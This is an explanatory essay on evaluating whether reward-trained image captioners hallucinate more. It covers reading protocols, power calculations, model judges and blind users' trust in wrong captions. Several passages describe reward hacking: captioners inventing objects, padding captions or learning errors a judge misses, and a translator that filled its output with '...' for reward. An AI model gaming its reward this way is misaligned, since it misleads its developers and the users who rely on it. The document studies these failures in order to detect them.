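The developer chooses the images before anyone has seen what the trained captioner writes about them. A random draw from the test set is the simplest choice. A second draw from photographs unlike the training data is also worthwhile, since Dai and colleagues found the largest rise in hallucination on such images. The captioner then describes every image once with its parameters from before reinforcement learning and once with those from after. The search settings have to stay the same, because they can also change the hallucination rate.

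The reader sees each image with its captions from before and after training, unlabeled and in random order, because a reader who expects training to help may judge the later caption more generously. If training has tripled the length of the captions, the reader will soon guess which is which anyway. Giving the two captions to different readers avoids this, but then neither reader can see that the captions disagree about an animal, which would prompt a second look at the image.

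The reader records each kind of error separately. For an invented photograph of a cat on a bed with a book, the record might look like this:

| Caption | Wrong object | Added object | Omission | Broken language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog on a bed with a book | dog for cat | – | – | – |
| a cat on a bed with a book and a lamp | – | lamp | – | – |
| a cat indoors | – | – | bed, book | – |
| a cat on a bed with a book area motionn | – | – | – | "area motionn" |

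Training often improves one of these columns while worsening another, and a single verdict of "better" or "worse" would hide that. The captioner that Nguyen and colleagues rewarded only for a low CHAIRi would do very well on added objects and terribly on omissions. Every caption leaves something out, so the reader should list the main objects in the picture before seeing the captions. A fifth column for anything else is useful because wrong colours, numbers and positions don't fit the other four.

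Some existing collections of human judgments work this way. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes one, THumB, in which annotators rate precision and recall separately and deduct points for poor language. For another, Reformulations, people corrected the errors in model-written captions, leaving a record of exactly what they thought was wrong. They changed 4,344 of 5,208 captions. When Berger and colleagues scored the original and corrected versions, CIDEr gave the corrected caption the higher score only 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, while CLIPScore did so 80.8% of the time.

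The readers need checking as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent here is to include some pairs of captions from the same version of the captioner. If readers consistently find more errors in the caption they read second in these pairs, the procedure is at fault. Adding a few captions with a deliberately swapped noun would show how many errors the readers overlook.

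### Which captions to read

A random sample of captions shows the captioner's ordinary output and gives an estimate of its overall error rate. But a small sample can easily miss rare faults. If an error occurs in 1% of captions, a random sample of fifty has a 61% chance of missing it.

A developer looking for reward hacking can instead sort the captions by reward and read the ones at the top. Like the whale in the swimming pool, a false caption there proves that the reward can overrate false captions, but not that it often does. With CLIPScore, the other top captions may well be padded. With CIDEr, the highest scores go to captions that nearly copy a reference, and most of these are probably true, so fifty accurate captions at the top of the list would be little reassurance.

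Sorting caption pairs by the gain in reward is a better way to find what training changed. For each image, a program subtracts the earlier caption's reward from the later one's. If a captioner had learned to add the nonexistent bench in Rohrbach and colleagues' example, the jump in CIDEr would probably put that pair near the top of the list. Reading the top fifty pairs shows how the captioner now gets more reward, whether by guessing at furniture, repeating words or describing the picture better.

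These pairs also make training look more effective than it was. They come from images where the earlier caption scored unusually badly, the later one unusually well, or both. Even if the same unchanged captioner had written both captions, the top pairs would seem to show progress, as long as the reward was somewhat correlated with quality. Reading the pairs with the largest drops in reward helps correct this impression, but judging whether the captions improved overall requires a random sample.

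### How many captions are enough

Rohrbach and colleagues' TopDown captioner hallucinated an object in 8.4% of its captions before CIDEr training and 13.6% after. If a share p of captions contain such an error, the chance of finding at least one in n random captions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A set of fifty captions has a 98.8% chance of including a hallucinated object before training and a 99.9% chance after, so anyone who reads fifty carefully will almost certainly find one. A short reading therefore shows that the captioner hallucinates, but it already did before training.

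Finding out whether training made the captions worse requires reading far more of them. In a sample of fifty, an average of 4.2 captions would contain errors before training and 6.8 after, but in about a quarter of such comparisons, chance would leave the later sample with no more faulty captions than the earlier one.

The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models, and it works equally well for captions. If the two versions describe separate random sets of images, with error rates p₁ and p₂, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs

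n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

captions from each version. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 8.4% and 13.6%, the answer is about 564 captions per version, or 1,128 in all.

With only fifty captions per version, the power to detect the true gap of 5.2 percentage points is about 13%. The observed gap would have to be at least 12 points to be statistically significant, more than twice the true gap. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that studies with small samples miss most real differences and exaggerate the ones they detect.

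Using the same images for both versions can cut the work considerably. Some pictures, such as a cluttered kitchen, are hard for both versions, and others are easy for both. Only the images where exactly one version makes an error help show which version makes more errors. For the same 5.2-point gap, the fewer of these images there are, the less random variation can obscure the change. If d is their share of all images, the expression in square brackets becomes d − (p₂ − p₁)².

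| Images where exactly one version makes an error | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 19.7% (the two versions' errors are unrelated) | 564 |
| 10% | 282 |
| 5.2% (the later version repeats every earlier error and adds new ones) | 143 |

In the middle row, only the later version makes an error on 7.6% of the 282 images (about 21), and only the earlier version does on 2.4% (about 7). McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. This gives 14² ÷ 28 = 7, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

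For a fixed amount of reading, captions of new images are at least as useful as extra captions of the same images. Extra captions average out only the randomness in the captioner's wording, while new images also average out the randomness in which images were sampled. Sampling several captions per image makes more sense when the counting is automatic, because extra captions then take little effort. In tests of language models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the models' answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions, and that averaging it out made it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

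Errors in a long caption often occur together, since a captioner that misreads a scene tends to get several things wrong at once. Checking 20 claims in each of 50 captions therefore gives less information than checking 1,000 independent claims. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping in language tests could make the margin of error a third of what it should be.

### What captioning papers do

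Berger and colleagues looked at how 314 papers on English image captioning evaluated their captions. The papers came from 15 leading conferences and journals and together used 71 automatic scores. Only 94 of the papers (30%) reported human evaluation in the main text. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 used it, but the share has generally fallen since 2015, the year after MSCOCO appeared.

Most often, papers showed people two captions and asked which was better. Almost as many had people rate captions on a scale. Others asked yes-or-no questions, had people find the right image from the caption, or had them answer questions using only the caption. Of the 94 papers, 19 reported whether their results were statistically significant and 6 reported how well the annotators agreed. For the rest, it is hard to tell whether a small preference reflects better captions or chance.

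Berger and colleagues do not report how many captions people read in these studies, but Card and colleagues counted the items people rated in studies from a 2019 language-processing conference. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. Card and colleagues estimate that the most common design, three raters and 100 items, can usually detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. Pasunuru and Bansal's comparison of 250 video clips was large by these standards.

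### What sighted readers miss

Most people see a captioner's output only in a paper's figures, which the authors choose. If 13.6% of the captions name objects that aren't in the image, the authors still have plenty of accurate ones to choose from. Even six captions picked at random would all be free of such errors 42% of the time. Figures that illustrate failures, including many in the earlier sections, have the same problem, because authors usually select them to make a point. Printing the captions for the first 20 images of a random list would be more informative and take authors little effort.

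When people choose the better of two captions, a fluent, detailed caption can win despite a false detail. Annotators in Cho and colleagues' study preferred the repaired CLIP-trained captions, but this does not show whether those captions contained fewer false objects. Preference may be the right measure of overall quality, but because it gives no error rate, there is good reason to have readers mark the errors before they choose.

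Readers also overlook errors, and those involving small background objects are probably the easiest to miss. Checking whether a picture of a kitchen contains a spoon means searching all of it, while a wrong main animal is obvious. If readers missed 30% of the errors from both versions, TopDown's rates would appear to be 5.9% and 9.5%. Detecting the smaller gap would then take about 838 captions per version instead of 564. Readers would miss fewer errors if they went through the caption noun by noun and pointed to each object in the image.

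A reader who sees only the reference captions misses whatever those captions leave out, just as a score based on them does. In an example from Berger and colleagues, such a score penalized a caption for correctly mentioning a blanket that none of the references included. Reference captions can speed up a reading, but the reader should settle any disagreement by looking at the picture.

### Readers who cannot see the picture

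Some of the people who rely most on captions cannot check them. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind or visually impaired people read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants to expect mistakes, and many captions came with a statement of the program's confidence.

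The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. When a caption did not fit its tweet, they tended to invent an explanation instead of suspecting an error. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton's account urged readers to prove wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an older man. The same participant had claimed to trust the captions only about half the time and to check pictures with a relative before sharing them, but admitted that they would probably have shared this one without checking.

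MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings on 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some were given wording that emphasised the chance that the caption was right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others were given wording that emphasised the chance that it was wrong. The second wording made people somewhat more sceptical of captions that did not fit their tweets. Average trust was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the first wording.

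This helps only when the program's confidence is reasonable and the mistake looks odd in context. One tweet was about an alligator on a golf course, and the caption described "a horse standing on top of a lush green field". The program gave this a 98% chance of being right, so even the cautious wording put the risk of error at 2%. Another tweet asked for wildlife photographs and showed two otters, which the caption described as a bear swimming. The caption fit the tweet well, as MacLeod and colleagues judged, so a reader who could not see the picture would have had no reason to doubt it. Nothing suggests that reward training caused either error, but both are real cases of a captioner naming the wrong animal in a way that someone relying on the caption could miss.

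Captioners have improved a lot since then. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind or low-vision people use an app based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for two weeks. The researchers compared the app's one-sentence descriptions with the photographs and found no hallucination in 91.8%. In the group's earlier study of an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions received the top accuracy score. The GPT-4o app was less reliable on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly. Many of these errors were small but important, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

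Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came when they could check an answer, by acting on it or asking someone. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it. The app said no, but a friend who was there could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant would probably have given the answer a normal rating. Users had been noticeably more sceptical of the older model, so people seem to sense when a system is often wrong, but individual errors are much harder to detect.

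*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that people often blamed minor errors on the lighting or how they had held the camera. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that blind users have developed many ways of checking AI descriptions, but that errors remain hard to detect without sight.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried to help people spot unreliable claims by showing them how descriptions differed. They asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out such claims about nine images, chosen because models were likely to disagree about them. Each person saw three images with a single description, three with a list of nine descriptions from three models, and three with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

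| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | False claims correctly flagged (total) | Claims flagged by mistake (total) | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one description | 0.53 | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| list of nine | 2.24 | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| summary of differences | 2.62 | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

Seeing the differences helped a great deal, though it cannot expose a mistake that all the models make. The results for single descriptions are more worrying for anyone training a captioner, because the most common reason for flagging something was a lack of detail (13 of 24 cases). A reward that encourages plausible details could therefore make captions seem more reliable to these readers while making them less accurate.

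Blind readers can judge whether a caption is useful, and automatic scores are a poor substitute for their opinion. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between CLIPScore and blind and low-vision people's overall ratings of image descriptions. Part of the reason is that CLIP does not distinguish text meant to replace a picture from text meant to accompany it. Training CLIP to prefer the first kind raised the correlation to between 0.20 and 0.29. A developer of captions for blind people needs blind readers to judge whether a caption provides the information they want, and sighted readers to check whether that information is true.

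### Models as readers

A vision-language model can read thousands of captions in the time a person takes to read fifty, but it has to be given the image. Sarto and colleagues' survey of caption scorers includes CLAIR, which has the language model GPT-3.5 compare a caption with the references without seeing the image. CLAIR agrees with human ratings better than CIDEr does on several collections. On FOIL's swapped nouns, however, it picks the correct caption only 81.4% of the time, less often than CIDEr does even with one reference, and much less often than FLEUR, whose model sees the image. A model that agrees with people's general ratings may therefore still miss a wrong animal.

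A model that sees the image can still be unreliable in some respects. Xing and colleagues' two judges, for example, both had length biases. When a model is used to compare two versions of a captioner, it also matters whether it makes the same mistakes on both.

Suppose a model reader notices a share s of the captions that contain a hallucinated object and wrongly flags a share f of those that do not. If the true rate is p, the rate it reports is

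s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s at 80% and f at 5%, TopDown's reported rate would still rise, from 11.3% before training to 15.2% after. But the captioner may have learned to make errors that this reader tends to miss. If s fell to 50% for the later captions, their reported rate would be 11.1%, and the rise would disappear.

This is most likely when the same model provided the reward, since training favours the errors that model misses. A developer should use a different model as the reader and have people check a random sample of its decisions on each version's captions, including captions it did not flag. The developer can then estimate s and f for each version and use them to correct the rates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a more formal method of this kind for showing that a failure rate is below a set limit even when the AI judge is imperfect.

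### Using reading and counting together

An automatic count finds only the errors its designer thought of. For example, Pang and colleagues trained a reward on experts' markings of translation errors and used it to score each word of a Chinese-to-English translator's output. The reward gave "..." close to the maximum score every time, and by the end of training more than three quarters of the translations contained it. A program that checked for mistranslated nouns would have missed this, but anyone reading a few translations would have noticed it. Pang and colleagues call for quality control or manual inspection whenever developers train on learned rewards.

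Once a reader has found a fault, a program can often measure it. Captions that stop at "on the side of a" are easy to spot by eye, and a program can count them using a short list of final words, as Sarto and colleagues did. CHAIR can check the captions for all 5,000 of Rohrbach and colleagues' test images for hallucinated objects, so no one needs to read 1,128 captions to establish that TopDown's rate rose. With 5,000 images, the 5.2-point rise is more than eight times its standard error, even if the two sets of captions are treated as independent.

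CHAIR cannot count objects outside its list, so a developer might begin by reading fifty random captions and fifty with the largest gains in reward. The developer could then devise a way to count each kind of error they contain and apply it to the whole test set for both versions. After any change to the reward, the developer should read a fresh sample, because the next captioner may make a kind of error that none of the counts covers.
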